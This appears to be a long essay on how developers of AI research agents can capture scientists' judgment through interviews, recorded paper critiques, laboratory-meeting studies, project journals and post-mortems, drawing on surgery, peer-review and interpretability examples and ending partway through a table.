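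The 29 decisions include which features of a problem matter, which part of the plan is most uncertain, whether a piece of information is believable, whether an anomaly deserves follow-up, how well the current approach is working, and whether the problem can be solved. One doctor, for example, had a patient with liver failure and an earlier diagnosis of HIV. Some features of the case made the doctor doubt that diagnosis, so the team looked for diseases that could cause both liver failure and a false positive HIV test. They hypothesized Q fever, a bacterial infection. This short account was coded as containing at least seven of the decisions.

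The average interview contained 85% of the items on the list, and all 29 had appeared by the fifth structured interview. That is impressive agreement across fields as different as surgery and theoretical physics, but some of it comes from the method, because the coders already had a list to match statements against and some interview questions pointed to particular items. The items are also broad. For example, almost any research project requires deciding what information is needed.

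In making their decisions, the experts all adopted early on what Price and colleagues call a predictive framework, a mental model of the problem's important features and how they affect one another. The physicist Carl Wieman, who led the group, gives an example in *How to become a successful physicist*. A researcher who cools atoms with laser light might begin with a model of how light and atoms exchange momentum. If her data look reliable but contradict the model, she may add an effect she had left out, such as the way the laser's electric field shifts the atoms' energy levels. According to Wieman (2022), experts constantly ran thought experiments on such models.

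However, the list contains very little about the judgment behind each decision. Price and colleagues recorded that experts made a choice but deliberately left out how they made it, because that varied greatly with the field and the person. Wieman writes that the skill was in the quality of the judgments and that it depended on knowledge of the discipline. A student who wrongly concludes that a result is believable has made the same decision on the list as an expert who judges it correctly. The structured interviews included no beginners for comparison, so they cannot show which of the 29 decisions beginners skip.

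The list is also weakest on the kinds of research judgment that are hardest to find elsewhere. Only 61% of the structured interviews included a decision about what is important in the field, and 74% included one about whether the problem was solvable. This is partly because many engineers were assigned their problems, and for doctors the importance of the problem was obvious. The interviewers also asked only about problems that the experts had eventually solved, so nobody described a project they had given up. Price and colleagues expect that failures involve the same decisions, made badly or not at all. They point out that the successful projects contained plenty of dead ends. For example, one biologist's worms kept crawling off the plate until she switched to another strain, though that takes much less nerve than abandoning a year's work.

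The 29 decisions would make good interview headings for a developer of AI research agents, or a checklist of points at which an agent should stop and think. The developer would still need interviews about particular cases to learn what to conclude at each point. Some evidence suggests that such conclusions are not merely personal. Wieman reports that skilled practitioners tend to make similar decisions on realistic problems within a discipline and justify them similarly, while students do not. His group designed these problems for testing, so agreement on open research questions could be much lower.

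### How much experts leave out

Advocates of cognitive task analysis (CTA) often say that experts leave out about 70% of their decisions when describing how to do a complex task. Yates, Feldon and Clark, in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, state this as a general fact about experts, but it rests on small studies of surgeons.

In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (2012), Clark, Pugh and colleagues had ten trauma surgeons describe the same procedure. Four described it from memory, five with the help of a simulation, and one in a cognitive task analysis (CTA) interview. The surgeons who described it unaided left out nearly 70% of the decision steps, so this version of the figure comes from about four people.

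For *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three surgeons teaching an emergency procedure for opening a patient's airway through the neck. They compared what each surgeon said with a list of steps they had compiled from interviews with three other surgeons. The teachers left out 51% of the actions, 71% of the clinical knowledge and 73% of the decisions. But the list contained only five decisions, so if one of the three teachers had mentioned one more, the last figure would have fallen by almost seven percentage points.

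The best estimate for research is lower and less precise. Feldon (2007), in *Experimental design and analysis strategies*, studied people with different levels of expertise as they designed experiments and evaluated the results. They could clearly state their overall strategy, such as starting from a strong prediction and interpreting everything in relation to it, starting with a complicated exploratory design in the hope of seeing a pattern, or running the simplest possible experiments one after another. But they left out at least 48% of the steps they had taken. That figure covers steps of every kind and includes people who were not experts, so it does not measure the share of decisions that senior scientists omit.

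These percentages also depend on what the researchers compared the descriptions with. In the airway study, a step that all three of the other surgeons forgot would not be on the list, so the true omission rate could be higher. A teacher may also have left out a step because he does the procedure differently, which should not count as an omission. This problem would be much worse in research, where two good scientists may take different routes to the same result.

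Structured questions recover some of what is missing. When the three teachers in the airway study later sat for CTA interviews, they described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% with prompting. The usual way to fill the remaining gap is to interview several experts. If each surgeon's omissions were random, two interviews would cover about 88% of the steps and three would cover about 96%. Real coverage will be lower because experts tend to leave out the same steps, the ones they do without thinking.

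How many people to interview depends on how much detail the developer needs. Price and colleagues found all of their broad decisions within five structured interviews. Zupanc and colleagues, who wanted the specific knowledge and skills behind colonoscopy, drafted a framework from their first ten doctors and revised it substantially after analysing all 20. They added two more items after review by six experts. Recording the cues that make scientists in one specialty distrust a result will probably take more interviews, as the colonoscopy study did.

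Surgical educators generally merge several experts' accounts into one agreed version, which makes sense for a procedure with a standard method. Merging scientists' accounts could remove the most interesting material, because two scientists who disagree about when to stop may each be right about their own kind of project. An interviewer should keep both answers and go back to ask each scientist what would make them switch to the other's answer.

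### Whether the material teaches anyone

Teaching experts' answers to beginners should do little good if those answers are mostly invented, and the best test of this comes from surgery. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery* (Edwards, Coombs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 12 studies, ten of them randomised trials, with 327 participants in total. In the studies that described how the teaching material was obtained, researchers had interviewed more than one expert about the steps and decision points of an operation, then turned the results into courses, software or phone apps.

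CTA-based training raised surgical trainees' scores on procedural knowledge by 1.36 standard deviations and on technical performance by 2.06, compared with conventional training. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee in the CTA group knew more than about 91% of the conventionally trained group and performed better than about 98% of them. Effects this large are rare in education and deserve some suspicion. Each estimate pools only four trials, and most of the studies measured performance on simulators or models. The one study that reported patient outcomes, on inserting catheters into large veins, recorded no complications in the CTA group and two in the conventionally trained group, too few to be strong evidence.

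The cause of the improvement is also uncertain. Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, point out that earlier studies of CTA-based teaching changed both the source of the content and the design of the lessons. A well-designed course might produce better results than an ordinary one even if both used the same content. The surgical results are therefore stronger evidence for combining expert interviews with good lesson design than for the interviews alone.

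Medical students did not clearly benefit. In the two studies that compared technical performance among students only, the CTA group did no better than the group with conventional training. Edwards and colleagues suggest that learners need some experience of surgery before they can use an expert's decision points. An AI research agent may have read more papers than any trainee but never have spent three months on a failing project, so we can't tell from these results whether it is more like the students or the experienced trainees.

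Instructions for a machine may also need more detail than instructions for a person. Skinner, Diller and colleagues (2018) were building software to tutor surgeons in using an operating robot. In *Development and application of a multi-modal task analysis to support intelligent tutoring*, they argued that existing forms of cognitive task analysis might not be detailed enough for this, and extended the method to cover perception and hand movements as well as thinking. A human trainee who reads "stop if the tissue looks wrong" can ask what wrong looks like, but software has only what someone wrote down, as does an agent with a one-line rule in its prompt.

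### Whether remembered reasons are real

A scientist who explains a two-year-old decision in an interview may be making up her reasons without knowing it, and Nisbett and Wilson's experiments give good reason to worry about this. Unlike in a live think-aloud, she also knows how the decision turned out, which can lead to hindsight bias.

Price and colleagues answer that they avoided the problem by recording only which decisions people made. A scientist is much more likely to remember switching methods than to remember correctly why she switched, and the coders could compare her account with what the project involved. In one interview, a doctor explained that he reconsidered a diagnosis partly because the patient seemed honest. The coders recorded that he had judged whether the information was believable. They did not need to know whether he remembered his reasoning correctly, because he had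 then considered other diagnoses and looked for further evidence.

This is a good defence of their list, but it does not help anyone who wants the reasons. CDM interviewers ask how the person understood the situation, and Feldon's later study suggests that such explanations are often inaccurate. A careful interviewer can reduce these errors by asking what the scientist saw before asking what she concluded, and by checking her answers against anything she wrote at the time. For example, if she remembers having doubts since February but an email from March shows that she was still enthusiastic, her memory is probably wrong.

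It may not matter much to someone building an agent whether the reason a scientist gives for a decision was her real one. Suppose she says she stopped a project because three different remedies had all failed in the same way, when in fact she was tired of it. Her stated reason could still be a good rule, and a developer can test it on other cases. But if she invented the reason, the developer has only a clever person's suggestion, without the assurance that she relied on it in a successful career.

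Scientists may accurately remember a decision in which their judgment was poor. Van de Wiel cites Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who argued in 2009 that people develop reliable intuition only where the environment is predictable enough to learn from and they have had enough practice in it. Stockbroking is a standard example of a field that doesn't meet these conditions. Scientists can probably develop reliable intuition for spotting a badly tuned baseline, but they may not for deciding to abandon a project, because they get so little feedback on such decisions.

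### An interview about an abandoned project

In an invented example, a researcher spent seven months trying to build a detector that would predict from a language model's internal activity whether its next answer would be wrong. When asked why she gave up, she says, "It just wasn't going anywhere," which is probably sincere but of no use to an AI research agent.

The interviewer gets the dates from the scientist's lab notes. In January the detector was right 78% of the time on trivia questions, where guessing would have scored 50%. In March she tried it on medical questions, and it fell to 58%. Over the next three months she tried more training data, then a larger model, then reading the activity from a different layer of the network, and scored 60%, 59% and 61%. In July a colleague trained a simple classifier on only the wording of each trivia question, without the model's activity, and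 it scored 76%. The scientist stopped working on the detector two weeks later.

The timeline shows at least three decisions: to continue in March, to continue after each failed remedy, and to stop in July. The interviewer asks what she saw in the spring that bothered her, and she first says nothing was helping. The interviewer then asks how that differed from an ordinary bad month. "They were all helping by the same tiny amount," she says. "If it had been short of data, more data should have done more than switching layers." This is the cue, which her first answer did not mention. When the interviewer asks what a new student would have made of the same numbers, she says he would have seen 58 become 61 and called it progress.

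The interviewer then asks what else she could have done in July. She had the option of publishing the trivia result by itself until the colleague's classifier reached 76% from the wording alone. This meant her detector had probably learned which questions were hard and almost nothing about what the model was doing.

Her answers to the what-if questions give the conditions under which she would have decided differently. If one remedy had raised the score to 68%, she would have spent another two months on it. If the colleague's classifier had scored only 55%, she would have written a paper about trivia questions and left medicine for later. The interviewer also asks about a grant report that was due in August, and the scientist says that without it she might have kept going until the autumn. She stopped because of the evidence, but the report may be why she stopped in July, so a rule drawn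 from her decision should not include the date.

The interviewer can now write a rule that an agent could follow. Suppose a method works on the data it was developed on but performs close to chance on new data, and several remedies aimed at different causes have each gained no more than about three points. The agent should stop trying remedies and test whether a simple baseline that uses only superficial features can match the original result. If the baseline matches it, the agent should recommend ending the project. Otherwise, the original result may support a narrower claim. The rule does not apply if one remedy produced a large gain or if all the remedies addressed the same suspected cause.

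When the researcher reads this, she adds that she should have trained the simple classifier in January, since it would have taken a day. That is excellent advice, but she worked it out only after July, so the interviewer should store it as a later lesson, separate from the account of what she did.

The rule's thresholds are its least certain parts. She tried three remedies because she had three ideas, and she has never seen one raise the score to 68%, so her answer about that case is a prediction of what she would do. It is still an expert's judgment of a clearly described situation, and the interviewer can put the same situation to other researchers. If nearly all of them would continue at 68% and stop at 61%, the condition is probably sound. If they split evenly, the interviewer should add to the rule that experts disagree, and use the next interviews to try to find out what they disagree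 about.

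## Recorded critiques of papers and results

A scientist critiquing a paper has it in front of her while she talks, whereas an interview about an old decision depends on what she remembers. Other experts can read the same paper without knowing what she said, so their judgments can be compared with hers. That comparison isn't possible for an old decision, because no other expert can face it. Each remark in a critique can point to a sentence, figure or table, so someone else can check whether it is true. A critique also takes hours instead of months, and the scientist doesn't have to reveal her unpublished work.

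A drawback of recorded critiques is that the researcher is judging work that someone else chose and finished. Her critique is good evidence about which results she trusts, but weaker evidence about what she would try next or which problems she would pursue. Critiquing proposals, such as the pairs of safety proposals in *TASTE*, is closer to choosing a project.

### How to record a critique

Before an expert reads a paper, the organiser removes the authors' names, their institutions, the journal and any sign of how other scientists received it. An expert who knows that a famous group wrote the paper, or that someone has failed to replicate it, may look for reasons to confirm what she already believes. If she recognises the paper anyway, she should say so, and the organiser should mark the record. The organiser should also keep the exact version she read, because a sound criticism can look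 mistaken after the authors fix the fault.

The recording starts before the expert has read any of the paper. She thinks aloud as she reads, and the organiser asks nothing until she has finished. In an invented example, she is given a paper on a program said to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays with 95% accuracy. She skips the introduction, opens the table of patients and says, "Hm, the sick ones are from one hospital and the healthy ones are from another."

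The organiser then asks the expert which flaw matters most. The expert also disliked a figure and thought a citation was missing, but she picks the problem with the hospitals, because the program may have learned to recognise a hospital's scanner instead of the disease. Without this question, a developer would have a list of complaints and couldn't tell which one decided her judgment of the paper. She must be free to answer that no single flaw did.

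The expert should then give a verdict on a specific claim and state their confidence in it, since decisions to accept or reject a whole paper are erratic. In 2021 the AI conference NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two separate committees. According to *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the committees disagreed on 23% of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been different with new reviewers. The pneumonia expert might instead give a 10% chance that the program would be at least 90% accurate at a third hospital, which someone could later test.

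The last question is what evidence would reverse her verdict. She says she would believe the claim if the program still scored above 90% when the sick and healthy patients came from the same hospital. This question serves the same purpose as the what-if questions in an interview.

### Turning an assessment into 45 steps

This protocol lets the expert reach her verdict however she likes. In *STRICTA*, Dycke, Zečević and colleagues (2024) instead set the steps in advance. They interviewed a biomedical professor and a postdoc separately about how they assess papers, combined the answers into a graph of 45 steps, and revised it with both of them. Three doctoral students then tried the graph on an article.

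At each step, the reader reads part of the paper, extracts something from it, such as the results in a figure, or infers an answer from her earlier answers, such as whether the results are plausible. Arrows in the graph show which earlier answers each step depends on, and the last step is the verdict.

Participants completed the steps as a questionnaire for 22 recent preprints, giving 4,371 answers in 93 assessments. At least three people assessed each paper. Dycke and colleagues describe the participants as roughly 40 biomedical experts, but 36 of them were postgraduate students on a university course, who assessed four of the papers. Eight doctoral and postdoctoral researchers and two specially trained students assessed the other 18.

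Chance-corrected agreement on the yes-or-no steps was 0.42, which is typical of peer review scores. The written answers were most alike when people had to extract something from the paper, and differed most when they needed background knowledge, such as what plots of a certain kind usually look like. People apparently saw much the same things in the paper but compared them with different things they remembered, much as the supervisor compared the student's 61% with a figure he happened to remember.

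Dycke and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to the yes-or-no answers to estimate how much each step affected the verdict. The average causal effect of a step X on the verdict Y is

$$\text{ACE}(X,Y) = E[Y_{x=1}] - E[Y_{x=0}]$$

The effect of a step is the average verdict (1 if positive, 0 if negative) when the model's answer at that step is set to yes, minus the average when it is set to no. Deciding that the conclusions fully answered the research questions raised the chance of a positive verdict by 37 percentage points. Deciding that the writing was clear raised it by 20 points, as did deciding that the conclusions were relevant. Deciding that the paper used the usual figures for its method made almost no difference.

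The conclusion that readers favour well-written papers regardless of the science is plausible, but it depends on the graph having the correct causal directions. A reader who already likes a paper may also find it clearer, and this would appear in the model as an effect of the writing.

The model also estimated what would have reversed 25 negative verdicts. When Dycke and colleagues varied only the five steps about figures, the model estimated that making the figures match the text would have been enough in 60% of cases. The people who gave the verdicts could have answered this themselves, which is a good reason to ask experts what would change their verdict while they are still present.

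Finally, they gave four language models a paper and one person's verdict on it, and asked the models to reconstruct that person's answers. They scored the yes-or-no answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false and missed positives. GPT-4o scored 0.72, compared with 0.80 for other people who had assessed the same paper, and the smallest model, Llama 3, scored 0.17. The models were about as accurate as people on the facts but judged more harshly than people, who said no only in extreme cases.

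Mistakes at early steps also caused mistakes at later ones. When the models received the person's own answers to the earlier steps, GPT-4o's score rose to 0.88. But simply giving the most common answer scored 0.85, so this is weak evidence that the model was following the person's judgment. All four models are old, and current ones would probably do better.

Such a graph is useful to a developer mainly because it shows where two experts begin to disagree, which a pair of opposite verdicts does not. It can miss anything the two interviewed experts did not mention. It also needs adapting to each field, since the biomedical version has no step for judging a new dataset, which matters in language-processing research. The *STRICTA* (2025) data are free to reuse with attribution.

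### Rating one criticism at a time

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, collected expert judgments of critiques written by others. They took 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*, and split the published reviews into separate criticisms. They added reviews by three AI agents, which could read the manuscript, supplementary files and code. Then 45 scientists, about half of them faculty, rated 2,960 criticisms of papers in their own subfields. The ratings took 469 hours in total, or a little over four hours per scientist for each paper.

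The scientists first decided whether a criticism was correct, meaning that the problem existed in the paper and the critic had stated it clearly. If it was, they rated its significance as 0 (better left out), 1 (marginal, such as a typo) or 2 (fixing it would meaningfully improve the paper). If it scored at least 1, they decided whether the critic had given enough evidence. The table shows averages across papers. The last column is the share of criticisms that were correct, scored 2 for significance and had enough evidence.

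| Source of the criticisms | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-rated human reviewer | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human reviewer | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms mattered more. GPT-5.2's lead in the last column is statistically significant, and the other two models are indistinguishable from the best human. The comparison is slightly uneven because the AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the typical human review contained seven, leaving more room for minor points. The AI reviewers also had to support every claim with quotations, which helps with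 evidence and probably made their reviews easy to recognise. However, the same scientists picked the best human reviewer for each paper, which favours the humans. All three models now have stronger successors.

Two scientists independently rated 908 of the criticisms. They agreed on correctness 86% of the time, on evidence 88% and on significance 60%. The first two figures overstate how reliable the ratings are, because almost every criticism passed on correctness and evidence, so even careless raters would often have agreed. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.28 for correctness and 0.12 for evidence. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less distorted by lopsided ratings and is 0.82 for correctness and 0.86 for evidence.

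That choice is reasonable for judging the ratings as a whole, but agreement is poor on the rarer label, "incorrect", which matters most to a developer who wants examples of bad criticisms. The two scientists agreed on only about 36 of the 165 criticisms that at least one of them called incorrect, so one expert's judgment that a criticism is incorrect is not a reliable label.

Reviewers also noticed different things. A language model compared reviews of the same paper and found that only 26% of one human reviewer's criticisms matched any in another human's review, and 27% matched any in an AI's. About a quarter of the AI's criticisms matched no human's, yet the scientists judged 82% of these correct. An expert who doesn't mention a flaw may therefore have missed it rather than rejected it. After several experts have recorded their critiques independently, the organiser should show each of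 them the flaws the others considered decisive and ask whether she accepts them. Otherwise the records will show far more disagreement than there is.

The most common complaint about the AI reviewers was that they lacked knowledge of the field's norms. One GPT-5.2 review criticized a particle physics paper for omitting details that outsiders would need to reproduce its analysis. The scientist who rated this criticism agreed that the details were missing, but explained that CERN keeps them internally and does not expect authors to publish them. An agent could learn little about this convention from the paper, because the physicists who wrote it had no reason to mention it. Asking experts to respond to a model's criticisms may be an efficient way to collect such knowledge.

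### How often critics get the paper wrong

Human experts misread papers too. Liu and colleagues had a language model check reviews of 101 papers from the NeurIPS experiment against the papers themselves. To mark a claim as refuted, the model had to quote at least eight consecutive words from the paper, and a program confirmed that the quotation was there. Of the 5,527 claims that could be settled from the paper alone, the model marked 18% as refuted. One reviewer, for example, was surprised that a paper didn't mention an earlier article, though the paper discusses it.

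The true rate may be lower, because Liu and colleagues had only the final versions of the papers. The paper's authors may have added that article after reading the review, and 89% of the refuted claims depended on something being missing. The checker may also be less accurate than its score of 48 out of 50 test cases suggests, because each test criticism was that a paper lacked a specific sentence, which is easier to check than a subtle misreading.

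*PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found much lower rates using labels based on expert annotations. A comment counted as a factual error if it misread the paper, overlooked something in it, summarised it inaccurately or made an assertion with no basis in it. Such errors appeared in 4.8% of comments on language-processing papers and 2.5% of comments on natural science papers, counting human and AI comments together. The natural science comments come from the 45-scientist study, where many of the criticisms that scientists called incorrect were errors of judgment, not fact.

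Liu's 18% does not directly conflict with Song's figures, because it is a share of the most checkable claims, while Song's are shares of whole comments under a narrower definition. A developer can expect between a few percent and almost a fifth of expert criticisms to be false, depending on which claims are counted.

Agreement between experts does not solve this problem, because two reviewers can overlook the same paragraph. In the NeurIPS data, claims raised by both committees were about as likely to be refuted by the reviewed paper as claims raised by only one. The area chairs, who wrote the decisions, were much more likely to repeat a point if several reviewers had made it, but no more likely to repeat it if it was true.

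Automatic checking is not yet accurate enough to use alone. Song and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a paper and one comment at a time. It rated a false comment as less likely to be correct than a true one only 63 to 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Their own method first rewrites a comment as explicit statements. For instance, the question "Did the authors test other models?" becomes the statement that they did not. A cheaper model then checks each statement against the paper. The method was about as accurate as GPT-5.5 at half the cost.

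For now, a person should check at least the flaw the expert considers decisive before anyone reuses her critique. A test based on a false criticism would penalise an agent for reading the paper correctly, and training on one could teach an agent to claim that things are missing when they are not. If the paper seems to contradict the expert, the organiser should show her the passage and record her reply. If she withdraws the criticism but keeps her verdict, it was probably not her main reason.

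### Surprising results in laboratory meetings

Scientists also criticise each other's results at weekly laboratory meetings, where they think aloud without being asked. *How scientists think* describes a year the psychologist Dunbar spent in four leading US molecular biology laboratories, recording meetings and interviewing the presenters before and after.

He and his student Lisa Baker examined 70 results from four meetings of one laboratory. The scientists had expected 22 of them and were surprised by 18. The other 30 came from exploratory experiments with no prediction. So almost half of the results they had made predictions about were unexpected. Times Higher Education later reported that more than half of the experiments discussed in his recordings had unexpected results.

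Laboratory members had 176 exchanges about the surprising results and only 23 about the expected ones. Ten of the surprises contradicted the scientists' hypothesis, and eight of those led to a new one. In psychology experiments, by contrast, people tend to ignore evidence against their ideas.

Dunbar found that early in a project, the scientists ignored a surprising result if it conflicted only with a minor assumption they had made to get the experiment working. They paid attention if it conflicted with a central assumption of the field, or if it came late in the project. He found this rule by comparing what scientists did, without relying on anyone to state it, and an agent could follow it. But the rule describes the habits of a successful laboratory, and he did not test whether the ignored results deserved more attention.

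Colleagues also corrected each other's reasoning. At one meeting, a postdoc in an HIV laboratory drew 11 conclusions from five sets of findings, and the others narrowed, widened, replaced or rejected seven of them. A recording of the postdoc alone would have missed these corrections.

*Constraints on the experimental design process in real-world science* (Baker and Dunbar, 1996) quotes part of a meeting at a Canadian immunology laboratory. A graduate student was struggling with a technique that shows which cells in a tissue a DNA probe sticks to, and planned to switch from chemically fixed tissue to frozen tissue. The head of the laboratory asked about her positive control, a sample the probe was known to stick to. Without one, a blank result could mean that her hypothesis was wrong or that the technique had failed. He then asked which method other laboratories used and whether fixed tissue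 would be less work.

Baker and Dunbar drew four criteria for judging a planned experiment from the whole discussion: whether its result can be interpreted, whether it is likely to work, whether it is worth the effort, and whether other scientists will accept it. The list may be incomplete because it comes from a single meeting. Meetings also involve social pressures that a private critique does not. For example, a student may keep quiet about a flaw in her supervisor's favourite idea.

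### What written reviews lose

At the same meeting, the head of the laboratory said that his preference for fixed tissue was partly a "personal bias". He admired another laboratory that used fixed tissue and thought that if they could make it work, his own group could too. A reviewer would probably leave this out of a journal report, but a developer needs to know it to decide how much weight to give the advice.

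Other reasons are lost because people forget them. Dunbar (1997), in *"On-Line" Inductive Reasoning in Scientific Laboratories*, reports that scientists interviewed as little as two days after a meeting or discovery had forgotten key parts of their reasoning, and that the transcripts surprised them. A reviewer who writes her report a few days after reading a paper may also have forgotten some of her reasoning.

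One advantage of written critiques is that reviewers can correct their mistakes as they write. A reviewer who starts to write that a control is missing may look again, find it and delete the complaint, whereas a recording of her first reading keeps the mistake. It is therefore worth collecting both and marking which recorded remarks she dropped from the written critique.

The biggest omission from written reviews is probably the checks that a paper passes. If the patients in the pneumonia study had all come from the same hospital, the expert would have said "fine" and moved on. Her written review would not mention hospitals, and only the recording would show that she checks where the patients came from before she reads the results.

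## Annotated project post-mortems and research journals

A project post-mortem describes what researchers decided over weeks or months and how those decisions turned out. It can cover projects that never became papers and left no other public trace. Critiques and think-aloud recordings usually end before anyone knows whether the judgment was right, and interviews depend on the scientist's memory of what she expected.

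How far a developer can trust such an account depends on when it was written. A researcher who keeps a journal writes before she knows how the project will end. If she writes a retrospective afterwards, she can explain which decisions mattered, but she may no longer remember what she expected. Other people can then annotate the retrospective with questions and objections. For example, *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept and Kwa, 2023) is a public written dialogue about the year that Kwa, an AI safety researcher, spent at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The format let people from the research group disagree without having to settle on one account.

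### A journal written during the work

*Thomas Kwa's research journal* contains notes that Kwa published every few days for about three weeks in November and December 2023. In the first week he was studying how KataGo, a program that plays Go, plans ahead. He had altered its network to choose the worst move instead of the best, and early results looked promising. But he suspected that the network had learned something trivial, such as always playing in the corner, so he adapted some visualisation code to look at the moves and found that it was playing in one of two corners. He wished he had checked earlier, but he continued the project and planned to rule out moves near the edge of the board in the next training run.

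The entry shows his decision to distrust a good result, the check he chose, and his decision to repair the project instead of dropping it. A paper would probably mention only the rule about the edge of the board.

Kwa then switched to circuit discovery, which means finding the small set of connections in a neural network that perform a particular task. He estimated that a basic version of his algorithm would take two days and that running the benchmarks might take much more work. He had the basic version two days later, and got one benchmark running on 27 November. A developer can check his forecast against these results because he recorded it before starting the work.

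The journal also records a slower change of mind. On Saturday 25 November, Kwa compared research directions and concluded that better circuit discovery was likely to be useful, partly because it might help remove capabilities from a model. By Tuesday he had found a paper that already did more than half of what he wanted. After talking to another researcher, he also thought that people who want to remove capabilities should perhaps optimise for that directly. He expected to have to choose between the two aims. Without the journal, he might easily have remembered a year later that he had had doubts all along.

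### The OPT-175B logbook

Engineers who train large models keep logbooks because they take turns watching the run. In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter language model, and announced in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* that it was also publishing its day-to-day training log. The log is 114 pages long and training ran from November 2021 to January 2022, according to *OPT-175B*, a reference page on the model. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) lists similar logbooks for other models and recommends them to people dealing with unstable training.

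Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) summarise the main decisions in *OPT*. When the model's loss shot up, the engineers restarted from an earlier saved copy with a lower learning rate. They chose a copy where the scaling factor, which the software adjusts to keep very small numbers from being rounded to zero, was at least 1.0. The size of the activity in the model's last layer also had to fall after that point instead of growing without limit. They also tried a simpler optimiser, the procedure that updates the model's weights, but progress soon stalled and they changed back.

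An agent could use the two cues almost unchanged. The engineers learned fairly quickly whether a restart had worked, but they learned less about why, because they changed both the starting point and the learning rate. To separate the two effects, they would have had to repeat part of the run on 992 expensive processors.

### Google DeepMind's negative result

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many features, only a few of them active at once, in the hope that each matches a concept people understand. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in SAEs, but in 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained why it was moving most of that effort elsewhere.

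They first had to decide what would count as evidence. Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare the features with, so they reasoned that if SAEs were eventually to serve ambitious goals, the method should already be useful for something. They wanted a measurable task that other people cared about and that might favour SAEs. They chose detecting harmful requests, including some disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. They compared SAEs with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity. They expected SAEs to have no advantage on familiar data but perhaps to do better on new kinds of jailbreak.

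The linear probe was nearly perfect on both the familiar data and the new jailbreaks. A classifier that used about 20 SAE features did well on the familiar data but clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. The team worried that the comparison was unfair because the SAEs had never been trained on the model's own chat responses, so they retrained the SAEs. This closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues write that this result alone would not have changed their plans. They were also persuaded by negative results from several other groups, and by how rarely anyone had shown SAEs beating a good baseline on a realistic task. Their account of why they gave up this line of research is unusually clear. They also question their own test, since they are now unsure that even a perfect SAE should have beaten the probe.

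They wrote all this afterwards, so their stated expectations could be unreliable. But they report that they expected the opposite of what happened. That makes the report more believable, because people's memories of their forecasts tend to drift towards the actual outcome.

### What knowing the outcome does to a record

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once we know what happened, that it was more predictable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments. Students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Some students learned nothing about the outcome. The rest read that one of the four had happened, which was often untrue.

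In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, students who had read that an outcome happened rated it as more likely than students who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Students who had read that the British won gave a British victory an average probability of 57%, compared with 34% among students who had not read the outcome. When Fischhoff told other students to answer as if they had not read the outcome, their estimates were still 9.2 points too high.

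Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read that the British had won gave more weight to a sentence about British officers learning caution after their defeats. A scientist who knows her project failed may likewise pick out early warning signs and sincerely report that they worried her at the time.

People's memory of their own forecasts has the same problem. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Up to six months later, people remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened, and lower for events that had not.

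These experiments did not involve scientists judging their own projects, and attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. The size of the bias is therefore uncertain, but writing down a forecast takes so little time that it is worthwhile even if the bias is small.

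Another mistake is outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its result instead of by what the person knew when she made it. Marin, a project that trains language models in the open, gives an example in its retrospective on a 32-billion-parameter model. The team fixed the model's unstable training by adding QK Norm, a well-known stabilising technique, and joked that it had been "too proud, too foolish to try" this earlier. But trial runs of models with 22 billion and 70 billion parameters had gone smoothly, so leaving QK Norm out was defensible on that evidence. If a developer kept the joke but dropped the trial runs, an agent would learn to see the decision as foolish.

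### Keeping the outcome separate

Hindsight leakage occurs when information about how a project turned out gets into a record that should show only what people knew at the time. Sometimes the wording reveals the outcome, as in "the doomed second dataset". More often, the choice of which details to include reveals it. If a researcher mentions one odd plot out of fifty because it later proved important, an agent tested on her account can guess that the plot matters just from its inclusion.

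The remedy is to write the record in two layers. Before the results arrive, the researcher writes down her options, her choice and the reason for it, what would change her mind, and the probability she gives to a specific result. In March, the researcher with the failing error detector might have written, "I think there's a 60% chance that more training data will get us from 58% to at least 65%." She saves this layer with a date and does not edit it. After the result, she or a colleague adds the outcome and any comments separately. A developer can then test an agent on the first layer alone and keep the second for training methods that use later outcomes.

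Kwa's journal contains a decision that shows the difference. As he tells the story, he tried his algorithm on a small model built to contain a known circuit of 11 connections, and it reported that two were enough. He suspected a bug and wrote more and more tests, but after much of a week it turned out that the two-connection circuit was correct. Told this way, the week looks wasted. The same decision can be written as a record:

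| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **First layer: before the outcome** | |
| Situation | First test of a new algorithm, on a model with a known 11-connection circuit |
| Evidence then available | A nearly perfect score with only two connections |
| Options | Look for a bug; Kwa mentions no others |
| Choice | Write more tests of the code |
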